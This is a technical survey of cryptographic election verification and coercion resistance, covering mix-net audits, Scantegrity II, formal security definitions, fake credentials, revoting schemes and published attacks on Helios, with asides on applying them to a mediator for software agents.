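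In the preferred version, the servers work in pairs, and the first server in each pair passes a list of ballots to the second. For each ballot on that list, a random bit determines whether the first server reveals where the ballot came from or the second reveals where it went. The servers never reveal both links for the same ballot, so nobody can follow a ballot through the pair. Both servers publish commitments to their links before the bits are generated, so they can't invent new ones to suit the audit.

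These audits reduce secrecy. Ballots with an open first link all pass through hidden second links, so observers can tell which half of the outputs they are in. In an election with 1,000 ballots, observers can therefore narrow each vote down to 500 outputs. With four reports to a mediator, they could narrow each report down to two. Jakobsson and colleagues also need a majority of the servers to be honest, instead of just one, which guarantees that both servers in at least one pair are honest. They considered letting each server open half its links independently of the others, but with 4,096 ballots this would take at least 36 rounds of shuffling to make it very unlikely that anyone could trace even one ballot all the way.

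A server that replaces a ballot with one of its own cannot produce a valid link for the replacement. Jakobsson and colleagues concluded that the audit catches each replacement with probability at least 1/2, so *k* replacements all go undetected with probability at most 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>. They suggested that officials compare this probability with the margin of victory. If the announced result is 54 to 46, altering four ballots could have turned a tie into that result, and the chance that all four alterations go undetected is at most one in sixteen. With a margin this small, officials would use a slower but stronger proof. In Florida's 2000 presidential election, an attacker would have had to alter at least 480 ballots.

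Eleven years later, Khazaei and Wikström found a way for a dishonest server to cheat with less risk of being caught. The server replaces an honest voter's ballot with a second copy of an accomplice's ballot, re-encrypted so that the two copies look different. It links both copies to the accomplice's original. Each link passes inspection on its own, so the audit catches the server only if it opens both, which happens a quarter of the time. Each replacement therefore goes undetected with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2.

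| Replaced ballots | Chance that all escape, as first claimed | Corrected chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 6% | 32% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 315 |
| 480 | 1 in 10<sup>144</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>60</sup> |

The correction makes no practical difference in Florida, but it matters a great deal in a small or close election. It also matters if all the servers conspire and the random bits come from a hash, because the servers can then retry in private. Khazaei and Wikström calculate that 2<sup>80</sup> attempts would let them replace about 192 ballots, compared with 80 under the original analysis.

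They also found a much worse problem, which is that the 2002 paper doesn't require auditors to check that the opened links lead to different ballots. Without that check, the first server can fill its whole output with re-encrypted copies of one accomplice's ballot, link every copy to the same original and pass the audit. The check was also missing from working software, including the Civitas voting system, a research group's private code, and Scantegrity, which uses a similar audit.

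Adding the check is easy, and the Civitas and Scantegrity teams said they had repaired their systems or were about to. The Scantegrity team also used the surviving records of earlier audits to examine past elections, and reported that nobody had tampered with them. If a mediator keeps its commitments and audit answers public, its clients could likewise check past mediations when someone discovers a flaw.

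Khazaei and Wikström found these problems while trying to prove the method secure. Its inventors had given only informal arguments for its security. Khazaei and Wikström advise against using the method with re-encryption at all, but they thought a proof was possible for Chaum's layered version once the flaws were repaired. Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2014) analyzed that version in *Formal Analysis of Chaumian Mix Nets with Randomized Partial Checking*. They describe the method as giving up some privacy and verifiability to gain efficiency.

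In the original method, the server commits to a source for each ballot on the middle list, so it can give two ballots the same source. *Mirrored Commitment*, by Lorek, Yung and Zagórski, fixes this by having the server commit instead to the one place each source went. To show where an audited ballot came from, the server names the source and opens its commitment, which must point to that ballot. The commitment can't point to two copies, so one of them fails if the audit picks it. This brings the chance of escaping detection back to 1/2 per replacement.

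### Proving a shuffle without opening any links

In 2001, Neff and, separately, Furukawa and Sako published much faster proofs that cover every ballot and reveal no links. Several such proofs now exist, and one common approach uses random weights.

Suppose the input votes are 1, 0 and 1. The server shuffles them so that the third comes out first, the first second and the second last, and commits to this order. Each input ballot then gets a random weight, say 5, 3 and 9. The weighted total of the inputs is 5 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 9 × 1 = 14. The outputs are 1, 1 and 0, and with the weights shuffled the same way, their total is also 9 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 14. If the server had changed the last output from 0 to 1, the total would be 17. Because the server had to fix the order and the outputs before the weights were revealed, the totals for a false list would match only by luck.

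Anyone can compute the encrypted weighted total of the inputs by raising each encrypted ballot to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. The server keeps the reordered weights hidden because they would reveal the shuffle. It gives a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden weights are the original weights in some order, and that with these weights the outputs encrypt the same total as the inputs.

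The work grows in proportion to the number of ballots and doesn't require eighty extra shuffles. One honest server is again enough for secrecy. Khazaei and Wikström note that researchers have broken or found weaknesses in most mix-nets that lack such proofs. In 2013, partial checking still had the advantage of working with encryption schemes that may withstand quantum computers. The newer proofs are also harder to get right, and reviewers later found a faulty one in a Swiss voting system.

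A proof of this kind would show that a mediator's shuffled list contains exactly the reports the agents submitted. The mediator would still need another proof of what it did with the list afterwards.

### A code under each oval

Scantegrity II adds a random audit to an ordinary paper ballot. The voter fills in the oval beside her candidate with a special pen, which also reveals a hidden code (Chaum, Carback and colleagues, 2009, *Scantegrity II*). In the version that Takoma Park, Maryland, used in 2009, the printer fills each oval with two inks of the same colour, and only the ink that forms the code's digits turns black when the pen touches it (Carback, Chaum and colleagues, *Scantegrity II Municipal Election at Takoma Park*).

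The three-digit codes are random for every ballot and never repeat within a race on the same ballot, so a code does not tell an outsider which candidate the voter chose. A voter who wants to check her vote copies the codes she has revealed and the ballot's online number onto a verification card. She then feeds the ballot into the scanner and takes the card home. On the election website, she enters the number and compares the codes shown there with those on her card. Other voters can ignore the codes, and officials can still count the paper ballots by hand.

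This avoids one weakness of Helios, because the voter marks her ballot without a computer. She can see that she marked the right name, but not whether the printer put the right code beside it or whether the system will turn that code into the right vote.

### Four ballots from code to vote

Suppose Ann and Ben are the only candidates, and four people vote. Each ballot has two codes, which the system calls X and Y in a secret random order. On ballots 1 and 4, X belongs to Ann. On ballots 2 and 3, it belongs to Ben. After the deadline for complaints, the public sees this table:

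| Ballot | Code X | Code Y | Code the voter revealed | Coded vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 417 | 902 | 417 | X |
| 2 | 155 | 638 | 155 | X |
| 3 | 746 | 290 | 290 | Y |
| 4 | 381 | 561 | 381 | X |

To decode these votes, the system shuffles them twice. Each time, it also changes X to Y or Y to X on some lines. After both steps, X means Ann and Y means Ben on every line. The system chose all the shuffles and letter changes before the election and published commitments to them.

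| Left mix (committed) | Middle list (public) | Right mix (committed) | Results (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot 2, keep | Line 1: X | To line 3, swap | Line 3: Y, Ben |
| Ballot 4, swap | Line 2: Y | To line 1, swap | Line 1: X, Ann |
| Ballot 1, keep | Line 3: X | To line 4, keep | Line 4: X, Ann |
| Ballot 3, swap | Line 4: X | To line 2, keep | Line 2: X, Ann |

Ann wins by three votes to one. A random choice then decides whether the system must open the whole left column or the whole right column. If it opens the left, observers can check how the coded votes reached the middle list. They learn, for example, that ballot 3 is on line 4 of that list, but not whether the right mix keeps or swaps its letter. If it opens the right, they can check how the middle list became the results. They learn that line 4 became a vote for Ann, but not which ballot it came from.

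Suppose the system changes ballot 3's vote to one for Ben by publishing Y on line 2 of the results. The right column is then wrong, because an X that the system kept should still be X. Changing line 4 of the middle list to Y corrects the right column but makes the left one wrong, because ballot 3's Y should have become X. One of the two columns is always wrong, so the audit catches the fraud half the time, however many votes it affects.

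To improve these odds, the system makes several sets of mixes with fresh random choices, and every set must produce the same result. Observers can't combine the left column of one set with the right column of another, because the middle lists have nothing in common. Carback and colleagues made 40 sets and audited 20 of them. With an independent coin toss for each of 20 audits, a false result would go undetected about once in a million times.

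This check would not catch a mistake in the committed moves themselves. If the right mix's committed move for ballot 3 had been "swap" from the start, Ann's vote would have become Ben's, and both columns would still match the published lists. Before the election, the trustees therefore opened half of the committed paths in full to show that they led to the correct candidates. They could not use these paths for real votes, since everyone could now follow them.

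A chance of one in a million would be too high with the hash that Helios uses. Carback and colleagues instead took their random numbers from the closing share prices of companies in the Dow Jones index, on a date after they had published the commitments. The system gets only one attempt, and anyone can look up the prices later. One drawback they found is that closing prices sometimes change after the close. A mediator could choose its audits the same way, but it couldn't draw its recommendations from public prices alone, because every agent could then work out what the others had been told.

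### Testing the printer

A dishonest printer could swap the two codes on ballot 1, putting 902 beside Ann's name. The voter would mark Ann, copy down 902 and find it on the website, but the tables would count it as a vote for Ben.

The print audit guards against this. At the polling place, anyone may take a blank ballot and mark every oval, which reveals all its codes. The auditor photocopies the ballot or writes the codes down, and poll workers record its number to exclude it from the count. After the election, the trustees open the commitments for that ballot, and the auditor checks that each code matches the candidate it was printed beside. If one ballot in ten had the wrong codes, 30 random audits would find none of the faulty ballots about 4% of the time.

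As in the Benaloh challenge, nobody casts a ballot they have tested. But cheating is harder for the printer than for a computer, because the printer finishes its work before anyone chooses which ballots to test. A failed print audit is also easier to judge than a failed test in Helios, because the audit reveals the codes for every candidate and the auditor's intention does not matter.

### Telling a false complaint from a true one

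A voter may complain that the website shows the wrong code. If officials must accept every complaint, a few liars can discredit an honest election, but if officials can dismiss complaints, real cheating can go uncorrected. The first Scantegrity handled complaints by going back to the paper ballots, but its designers found that complaints triggered these searches too easily. The hidden codes in Scantegrity II let outsiders tell who is at fault, a property called dispute resolution.

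Suppose five candidates are running, and a voter marks one of them and sees the code 417. To falsely claim that she marked another candidate and that the system changed her vote, she has to name one of the other four codes on her ballot, which she has never seen. Four of the 999 other possible codes are on her ballot, so a guess succeeds with probability 4/999, or about 0.4%. After she names a code, the trustees open the commitments, and everyone can see whether that code was on her ballot.

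An honest victim will pass this test. If she marked another candidate and saw 638, but the website shows 417, then 638 will be among the committed codes, and she is very unlikely to have guessed it. Many complaints together give clearer evidence, because on average fewer than one in 100 invented codes would be valid, while nearly all true complaints would name valid codes.

The odds depend on the codes being truly random. A programming error in the 2009 election reduced the randomness of each code from about 10 bits to 8.5, roughly as if there were only 360 possible codes instead of 1,000. In a five-candidate race, this would have raised a liar's chance to about 1.1%.

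Under this test, an honest voter who misreads a digit will usually look like a liar. Complaints must arrive before the trustees open the codes, because afterwards anybody can quote a valid one. Voters must also be unable to uncover extra codes in private, so postal voters in the 2009 election received no online number. Otherwise, someone could have revealed all the codes at home, reprinted the ballot and then accused the city of fraud.

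A mediator could give each agent a similar hidden code for every possible report. An agent whose report went missing could then prove which report it had submitted.

### The workstation and the paper

Scantegrity II relies heavily on the security of one computer. Before the election, the trustees enter their passwords at a workstation, which generates all the codes and tables. Anyone who copied its data could translate the published codes into votes. In the 2009 election, two of the four trustees working together could also have done this. By contrast, the later Helios trustees never need to assemble their key in one place.

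The audits would probably expose a false count even if someone controlled the workstation. But a person who knew the codes could pass them to voters, who could then make false complaints that looked valid, so the dispute test protects an honest election only while the codes stay secret.

The paper ballots need protection too. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County, claims on its *Scantegrity* project page that voters can validate the outcome regardless of faults in the custody of the ballots. That is fair when somebody loses or replaces a ballot, because the voter's codes would disappear from the website or change. But Carback and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people with special access could add marks to ballots, although Scantegrity makes this harder.

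Suppose a voter leaves one race blank, and an official fills in an oval before the ballot reaches the scanner. The website will show her a code she has never seen. She will know something is wrong, but she cannot prove it. A voter can use a hidden code to show that she marked an oval, but not that she left one empty.

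## What theory says about combining secrecy, checking and freedom from coercion

Helios lets a voter prove how she voted. Scantegrity II prevents this, but it needs a polling place and a well-guarded computer. To find out which of these compromises are avoidable, theorists first had to define the goals precisely enough to prove that a system meets them, or that no system can.

### Verifiability and blame

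Küsters and Müller (2017), in *Cryptographic Security Analysis of E-voting Systems*, define verifiability with the help of a judge, who could be anyone. The judge looks at the public data and the voters' complaints, then accepts or rejects the election. A correct result meets the goal γ<sub>*k*</sub>, which allows at most *k* honest votes to go missing or change and at most one vote for each dishonest voter. If three honest voters choose Ann, two dishonest people also vote, and the result is two votes for Ann and two for Ben, then one honest vote is missing. The result meets γ<sub>1</sub> but not γ<sub>0</sub>. A system is verifiable with tolerance δ if, whatever an attacker does (and leaving aside negligible amounts),

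Pr(the judge accepts and the result misses γ<sub>*k*</sub>) ≤ δ.

The tolerance, δ, is rarely zero, because some voters never check. In sElect, an internet voting system, each voter gets a random code, and the final list shows that code beside her choice. If each voter checks with probability *p*, the chance δ that an attacker alters more than *k* votes without a complaint is about (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*+1</sup>. If one voter in ten checks, an attacker could alter more than 20 votes without a complaint at most 11% of the time.

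The servers in sElect shuffle the ballots without proving that the shuffle is correct, so outsiders can't check the count on their own. The system is still verifiable end to end because the voters' own checks cover the shuffle. Conversely, a system can pass its separate checks and still produce a false result.

ThreeBallot, a paper system, shows how. Each voter fills in three slips, marking her favourite on two of them and every other candidate on one. She takes home a copy of one slip, and officials publish all the slips. Subtracting the number of voters from each candidate's marks gives the result. Suppose Clara votes for Ann, giving Ann two marks and Ben one. A dishonest voter, helped by a dishonest scanner, submits three slips all marked only for Ben. Ann now has two marks and Ben has four, so after subtracting two from each, Ben wins by two votes to none. Clara can find her slip on the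 list, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic, but her vote has in effect been counted for Ben. Küsters and Müller conclude that designers must prove the end-to-end claim itself, since no published list of smaller checks has been shown to guarantee it.

They also consider verifiability too weak in practice unless the judge can say who cheated, a property they call accountability. Whenever the result misses the goal, the judge must name at least one guilty party, except with probability at most δ, and must almost never accuse an innocent one. A failed Benaloh challenge often ends in a verdict such as "a voter, or the bulletin board, or all the trustees together", which has no consequences for anybody. In sElect, by contrast, the voter's device keeps enough data to follow her ballot through the servers and prove which one altered it. Two agents who use a mediator without accountability could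 learn that a check had failed but not whether the mediator or one of them was responsible.

### Secrecy, receipts and orders

Küsters and Müller define ballot secrecy by comparing two elections that differ only in how one voter votes. An observer, who knows how people tend to vote and may control some officials or voters, tries to tell which of the two took place. The parameter δ limits how well the observer can tell them apart.

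Secrecy of this kind doesn't stop a voter from revealing how she voted. *On Some Incompatible Properties of Voting Schemes*, by Chevallier-Mames, Fouque and colleagues, defines a receipt as data that, together with the public list, lets someone else confirm that a particular voter cast a particular vote. A system is receipt-free if no such data exists or if it is too hard to compute.

Coercion resistance deals with someone who gives orders during the vote. In the form that Küsters and colleagues gave it, the coercer wants the voter to follow a "dummy strategy", in which she passes messages between him and the system and does nothing else. The system resists coercion if she has a counter-strategy that meets two conditions. She must achieve her own aim, such as a counted vote for Ann, with overwhelming probability. The coercer must also be nearly unable to tell what she did:

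Pr(he concludes that she obeyed, when she did) − Pr(he concludes that she obeyed, when she didn't) ≤ δ.

Even a perfect system has a δ above zero, because the election result itself is evidence of how people voted. For example, a coercer might order a voter to choose Ben when she prefers Ann, in an election where two other voters each choose between them by tossing a coin. The coercer's best strategy is to conclude that she obeyed if Ben gets at least two votes. Ben gets them with probability 3/4 if she obeys and 1/4 if she votes for Ann, so δ, the difference, is 1/2. With 100 other voters δ falls to about 0.08, and with 10,000 to about 0.008.

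Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026) point out in *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* that the coercer can better detect disobedience by demanding a vote for a candidate whom hardly anyone supports. If that candidate gets no votes, he knows the voter disobeyed. The result can also break secrecy, since a unanimous result reveals everybody's vote. Theorists therefore compare a real system with an ideal one that reveals only the result.

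A voting system can resist coercion without keeping votes secret. Küsters and Müller show this with an otherwise perfect system in which every voter tosses a coin and, on heads, announces how she voted. Secrecy is terrible, but a coerced voter can lie in her announcement. Jonker, Mauw and Pang (2013), in *Privacy and Verifiability in Voting Systems*, instead count any claim of coercion resistance as a claim of secrecy, reasoning that a voter whose vote is visible needs no proof of it. Coercion resistance implies secrecy only if the coerced voter's counter-strategy hides her vote no better than the normal voting procedure does, which is the case in most systems designed to resist coercion.

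### Secrecy against unlimited computing power

Keeler and Smyth note that ElGamal, the encryption scheme Helios uses, is vulnerable to a quantum computer. Chevallier-Mames and colleagues prove that better encryption alone can't remove the problem.

The theorem covers elections that count the votes for each candidate and let anyone work out who voted. It assumes no private channels, so everything a voter sends is public. It also assumes a strict form of verifiability, in which only one result can ever pass the check for a given list of ballots. Under these assumptions, the votes can't stay secret from someone with unlimited computing power.

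In the proof, the attacker removes one voter's ballot from the list and uses brute force to find the only result that would pass the check for the shorter list. Subtracting that result from the full result gives the missing vote. In the small Helios example, all three ballots add up to 2 and the last two add up to 1, so the first voter voted yes.

This argument fails if a valid count needs a ballot from every registered voter, because the attacker then can't get a valid count from a shorter list. Chevallier-Mames and colleagues don't know whether any system could use this exception, and they consider the requirement unrealistic because one absent voter could block the election. A mediator could more easily require a report from each of its four agents, but any agent could then block the mediation by not reporting.

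A more useful option is to relax the strict sense of verifiability. The encrypted vote (4, 13) holds a 1 because 13 is 2 × 8<sup>2</sup>, and the 4 shows that the random number was 2. If the voter publishes only the 13 as a commitment, it could equally be 1 × 8<sup>6</sup>, which is a vote of 0. Even unlimited computing power can't reveal which she meant, because both are possible. But someone who knew that 8 is 2<sup>3</sup> could work out the 6 and open the same commitment as either vote. Secrecy is now permanent, but the correctness of the count depends on nobody being able to solve that problem during the election.

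Cuvelier, Pereira and Peters built practical voting schemes whose public audit data gives everlasting privacy in this way. But Chevallier-Mames and colleagues point out that in an earlier scheme of this type, the authorities could still open individual votes if they all conspired. Schemes of this type seem the better choice for a mediator whose agents worry about old reports leaking, because a cheat has to break the mathematics in time to affect a recommendation, while an eavesdropper can wait for decades.

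### Why secrecy needs checking

Cortier and Lallemand (2018), in *Voting*, prove that a system can't keep votes secret unless voters can check that their ballots were collected, provided that secrecy and checking rest on the same trust assumptions. A sealed black box that counts votes seems to offer secrecy without any checks, but it is private only for people who trust it, and if they trust it that far, they may as well trust it to collect their ballots.

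The following attack shows how ballot secrecy can depend on voters' checks. A server collects 500 encrypted ballots, and honest trustees decrypt only the total. To learn how Clara voted, the server keeps her ballot and replaces the other 499 with votes for Ben. If the total includes one vote for Ann, Clara voted for Ann. The server doesn't need to break any encryption, and only the other voters' checks could stop it.

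Replacing only a few ballots reveals less but also carries less risk of detection. Küsters and Müller observe that most internet voting systems can't offer perfect secrecy, because some voters never check and a malicious server therefore always has some chance of altering votes undetected. *Fifty Shades of Ballot Privacy* (Cortier, Lallemand and Warinschi, 2020) refines the 2018 result by showing that each of several levels of secrecy requires its own form of individual checking, and uses these levels to compare Helios, Belenios and Civitas.

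Splitting a mediator's key among trustees won't keep a firm's costs secret if the server that passes reports to the trustees can replace the other firms' reports with invented ones and see the result. The firm's secrecy therefore depends on its competitors checking that their own reports arrived.

### The random number as a receipt

In Helios, the random number that opens a ballot in an audit also works as a receipt. If a voter tells a buyer that the number behind her posted ballot (4, 13) was 2, he can repeat the audit's arithmetic and confirm that she voted 1. Helios erases the number when she seals the ballot, but a voter who wants to sell her vote can use software that keeps it.

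The second theorem by Chevallier-Mames and colleagues generalises this. Without private channels, a voter's public ballot can depend only on her identity, her vote, her private random number and public data. Verifiability requires each ballot to correspond to only one vote, so she can always use the random number as a receipt. A system can therefore be both verifiable and receipt-free only if some of the voter's communication stays hidden from a vote buyer.

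Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra drew attention to receipts in 1994. Jonker and colleagues credit them with recognizing that the system must enforce secrecy rather than merely offer it, and note that no earlier design did. Benaloh and Tuinstra relied on a voting booth, and later designers replaced it with a channel that nobody can tap. In one common arrangement, the authorities encrypt a vote for each candidate, shuffle the encrypted votes and privately tell the voter which is which. She picks one and never learns the random numbers used in the encryption.

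BeleniosRF is simpler for the voter, who encrypts her own ballot and sends it to a server that re-encrypts it before publication. If she used the random number 2 to make the ballot (4, 13) and the server adds 4, the published ballot is (18, 3), whose random number is 6. She knows only the 2, so she can't open the published ballot for a buyer. *Yes, we have no receipts* (Bentham's Gaze, 2016) explains that digital signatures and zero-knowledge techniques stop the server from changing the vote when it re-encrypts the ballot. The theorem still applies. A buyer who watches her send (4, 13) and learns the 2 knows her vote, and he can be sure the published ballot contains the same vote because the server can't change it.

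### Proofs that convince only their recipient

When the authorities privately tell a voter which encrypted vote is for Ann, they might be lying. The voter needs a proof that convinces only her, because she could give an ordinary proof to a vote buyer as a receipt.

A designated-verifier proof does this by showing that either this encrypted vote is for Ann or the authorities know Clara's secret key. The authorities prove the half about Ann honestly and fake the half about the key. Helios uses the same method to show that a ballot holds 0 or 1.

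Clara knows that she has never given anyone her key, so the half about Ann must be true. The buyer can't conclude this, because Clara could have used her key to prove the half about the key honestly and faked the half about Ann, even for a vote that was really for Ben. Her forgery would look exactly like a proof from the authorities.

This fails if the buyer watches the proof arrive, because he then knows that Clara didn't make it. It also fails if a coercer created her key and never showed it to her, because he then knows that she couldn't have forged the proof. These proofs therefore need a private channel and a voter who controls her own key.

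A mediator could attach such a proof to every recommendation. The agent would know that its recommendation followed from the rule but couldn't prove to a competitor what it had been told. In the dare-or-yield game, a player told to yield couldn't prove that instruction to the other player, who would then have had reason to dare.

### Fake credentials

Receipt-freeness doesn't help a voter whose coercer demands her password and votes in her place. Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson addressed this in 2005 with a scheme that uses fake credentials. According to Jonker and colleagues, the three wanted to protect voters from being forced to abstain, vote at random or hand over their credentials.

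1. At registration, while no coercer is present, the authorities give each voter a secret random string, her credential. They publish an encrypted copy of it.
2. To vote, she sends an encrypted choice and an encrypted credential through an anonymous channel.
3. If someone coerces her, she makes up another random string and says it is her credential. The coercer can vote with it, and the system accepts the ballot without complaint.
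4. When she is alone, she votes with her real credential.
5. After voting closes, the servers shuffle the ballots. The trustees then discard those whose credentials don't match any on the list and decrypt the remaining votes.

In the last step, the trustees compare credentials without decrypting them. They divide one encrypted credential by the other, part by part, and decrypt only the quotient. For example, (4, 13) and (18, 3) both encrypt 1. Dividing the second by the first gives (16, 2), which decrypts to 1, so they match. Dividing (4, 13) by (9, 16), which encrypts 0, gives (3, 8), which decrypts to 2, so they don't match. Before decrypting the quotient, the trustees raise both its parts to a secret random power, so that a mismatch doesn't reveal how far apart the credentials are.

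Comparing each of 10,000 ballots with 10,000 credentials takes up to 100 million of these tests. Later versions are faster, but Véronique Cortier, Pierrick Gaudry and Quentin Yang found in 2024 that the original scheme leaks statistical information when people vote more than once, and Qiao and colleagues report that most later versions share this weakness. The repair needs more computing than the original scheme. Küsters and Truderung had already found, in *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols* (2009), that whether Civitas, which implements the scheme, resists coercion depends on the conditions of its use.

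Fake credentials are hard to use because a voter has to hide one random string, invent another and lie convincingly to a coercer who may be standing next to her. The system also can't warn her if she mistypes her real credential, because a coercer could use the same warning to detect a fake one.

A software agent could easily do all this unless the coercer can read its memory. If the agent's owner or host can copy its entire state, the agent cannot hide a real credential from them.

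### Abstention and unusual ballots

A good test of any defence is whether a voter can secretly disobey an order not to vote. Helios fails because it posts each ballot beside a name or an alias, so a coercer who knows the alias can see whether the voter obeyed. Systems that use fake credentials pass because ballots arrive anonymously and the list doesn't show who used their real credential.

A coercer can also order a voter to fill in the ballot in an unusual way. With 20 yes-or-no questions, there are more than a million possible ballots, so if he dictates the answers to 19 questions he doesn't care about, the resulting pattern will probably be unique. If the system publishes whole ballots after shuffling them, he can look for that pattern. Using a fake credential or voting again doesn't help, because the trustees discard the ballot with the dictated pattern and the coercer can see that it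 is missing. The remedy is to publish less, for example only the totals for each question.

A change that improves secrecy can make this problem worse. Küsters and Müller consider a version of ThreeBallot in which honest voters always fill in their slips the same way and take home the slip with both marks.

| Voter | Three slips, with the receipt first |
|---|---|
| Honest, for Ann | Both marked; Ann; blank |
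| Honest, for Ben | Both marked; Ben; blank |
| Obeying an order to vote for Ben | Ben; both marked; blank |
| Pretending to obey but voting for Ann | Ben; Ann; Ann |

All honest voters have identical receipts, so the receipts and the published slips reveal nothing beyond the result. But a coercer can demand a receipt marked only for Ben, which the rules allow. A voter who shows him that receipt and still votes for Ann must put her other two marks on separate slips, which leaves none blank. Everyone else submits exactly one blank slip. If 100 people voted and only 99 of the published slips are blank, the coercer knows that she disobeyed.

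### Voting again

Many designers have tried to spare voters the work of hiding credentials by letting them vote more than once and counting only the last ballot. A coerced voter can obey and later replace her ballot. This works only if the coercer can't see that she did so and she has some time alone after he leaves.

DeVoS, a design from 2024, hides the second vote by dividing the voting period into rounds. In every round, a trusted party re-encrypts the ballot of each person who didn't vote, so the coercer can't tell a new ballot from a re-encrypted old one. According to Qiao and colleagues, voters can still sell their votes in DeVoS. DeVoS and an earlier design called VoteAgain fail if the coercer stays until the polls close.

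Rosario Giustolisi and colleagues designed Loki in 2024 to solve this last problem without giving voters a credential to hide. Each voter has a public record of encrypted ballots, and a trusted server adds fake ballots to it. The voter remembers which positions in the record hold ballots she cast freely, and includes an encrypted list of those positions in each new ballot. If she is coerced, she gives a false list. The server detects this and adds another copy of her last free ballot after the coerced one, so a vote she cast in private on Monday still counts even if the coercer stands beside her until the polls close on Sunday.

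Qiao and colleagues found two weaknesses. The first is that the coercer can guess the list. If the record has two entries and the voter has voted freely at most once, only three lists are possible: neither entry, the first or the second. The coercer can cast a ballot with each. Most people do vote only once, as about 95% of internet voters did in Estonia's 2021 local election. Using the Estonian figures, Qiao and colleagues calculate that the coercer succeeds at least 80% of the time if he can cast three ballots, and at least 27% of the time if he can cast only one.

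A correct guess also locks the voter out, because the server now treats the coercer's ballot as freely cast and its list no longer matches the one she remembers. To vote again, even with a private hour at the end, she would have to guess what he had done.

The second weakness is that Loki can reveal whether a voter obeyed an order not to vote. Its server adds at least one fake ballot to every voter's record, so a voter who disobeys normally has at least two. If the coercer sees only one, he can conclude that the voter obeyed. If the server imitates Estonian voters, as Loki's designers intended, about 95% of obedient voters would have a single ballot on their record, so the coercer could nearly always tell whether a voter had obeyed.

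Loki's designers had published a security analysis, but its definition of coercion resistance assumed that the server always recognises a coercer's ballot. The guessing attack disproves this assumption. They had written the definition for their own system, a common practice in the field. General definitions have problems too. Haines and Smyth (2019), in *Surveying definitions of coercion resistance*, had to patch one they considered unsuitable and simplify another because its combinatorial analysis was too burdensome to apply.

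### Why voter and authority need a shared secret

Qiao and colleagues prove that a large class of voting systems can't resist last-minute coercion unless the voter and the authorities share a secret beforehand, so better protection against guessing wouldn't have fixed Loki.

Without such a secret, the coercer can do anything the voter can do, because he has her signing key and nothing else distinguishes her from him. If a later ballot can easily replace an earlier one, he waits until she has voted and then votes last. If it can't, he votes first, and she can't undo it. He can choose whichever order suits him because the system is meant to work no matter when her private moment comes.

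The theorem has several conditions. The last valid ballot must count. Each ballot may carry a signal to the authorities of whether the voter cast it freely, and they must accept every honest signal. They must also judge each voter's signals without using other voters' data, and an honestly produced list must pass the public check. Voters must have a real chance of voting at either of the first two opportunities. Qiao and colleagues believe that all known systems intended to resist coercion meet the design conditions. The theorem would not cover a system with a different rule, such as counting the first ballot, but such a system would not necessarily be secure.

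The theorem means that designers must either guarantee every voter some private time at the end or give her a secret in advance and rely on her to hide it. Qiao and colleagues choose the second option in CR-Loki, their repaired version. Each voter gets a random credential at registration, and the server adds a ballot to her record at every time step in which she doesn't vote, so abstaining looks the same as voting. They prove that this version resists coercion. It also counts votes faster than the repaired 2005 scheme, but only because its server reads the credentials directly instead of comparing them in encrypted form, as the older scheme does, so voters have to trust the server more.

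For a mediator, the same reasoning suggests that an agent should receive its secret when it joins, before anyone has a reason to pressure it.

### Users, software and institutions

Theorems don't establish how often voters check their ballots. Küsters and Müller note that many voters don't check, and that others try but fail because procedures such as the Benaloh challenge are too complicated. Similarly, a proof of coercion resistance establishes that a counter-strategy exists, but not that a frightened person could carry it out.

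The physical assumptions can also fail. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* describes a former Israeli minister who posted a video of her husband in the polling booth and wrote that she had required him to film his vote. Because a phone can show others what happens in the booth, the paper accepts imperfect coercion resistance in return for simpler checks, arguing that large-scale vote buying would become known anyway. This does little for a voter under pressure from her family, because such pressure usually stays hidden.

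Most proofs also describe an idealised protocol rather than the program that people run. Küsters and Müller cite a 2015 code-level analysis of a simple Java voting system as the first of its kind. A proof may show that votes stay secret if one of three trustees is honest, but it can't show whether all three work for the same ministry or whether a foreign intelligence agency has broken into their computers.

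The law may require a kind of checking that no value of δ can provide. In 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that electronic voting machines are unconstitutional unless citizens can reliably check the essential steps of the election without special expert knowledge. A voter who uses a program to verify a zero-knowledge proof has to trust the program to check the count correctly.

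## What security reviews found in systems with proofs

Security reviewers examine the program that voters use, along with its specification, and try to make it accept a false result or reveal a vote. They have found serious flaws in systems whose designers had published proofs.

### Copying a ballot without reading it

In Helios 2.0, each encrypted vote came with a proof that it held 0 or 1. Only someone who knew the random number used to encrypt the vote was supposed to be able to make that proof. *Attacking and fixing Helios* (Cortier and Smyth, 2011) showed that a dishonest voter could copy another voter's ballot and its proofs from the bulletin board and submit them as his own. The copy passed every check because nothing in the proofs tied them to the person who made them.

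If Alice, Bob and Mallory vote on a proposal, Mallory can learn how the other two voted by submitting a copy of Alice's ballot, even though he can't read either of theirs. In the small example used earlier, Alice's ballot is (4, 13) and Bob's is (9, 16). With Mallory's copy, the three ballots multiply to (6, 13), which decrypts to a total of 2. Alice's vote and the copy together add either 0 or 2, so Mallory can work out both votes whatever the total.

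| Total | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No |
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes |

If Mallory had cast a vote of his own, he could have subtracted it from the total and learned that one of the other two had voted yes, but not which one.

In a larger election he needs accomplices to submit more copies. Cortier and Smyth estimated how many for French legislative elections, where each polling station announces its own totals. At an average station in Aulnay-sous-Bois, they expected 291 people to vote and a medium-sized party to get 38 votes. Nineteen copies would raise that party's count by half, which they assumed would be enough to reveal the vote. They admit that this model is naive. At small stations the attack doesn't depend on statistics, and in the rural district of Toul, nine stations had fewer than 50 registered voters and one had eight.

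Two earlier studies had concluded that Helios kept votes secret under the conditions they examined. Cortier and Smyth attribute one study's mistake to informal methods and the other's to too narrow a choice of scenarios. Their attack worked in a mock election on the then-current software, and the Helios developers acknowledged it, according to *D4.3 Results on a real life case study* (Cortier and Kremer, 2012).

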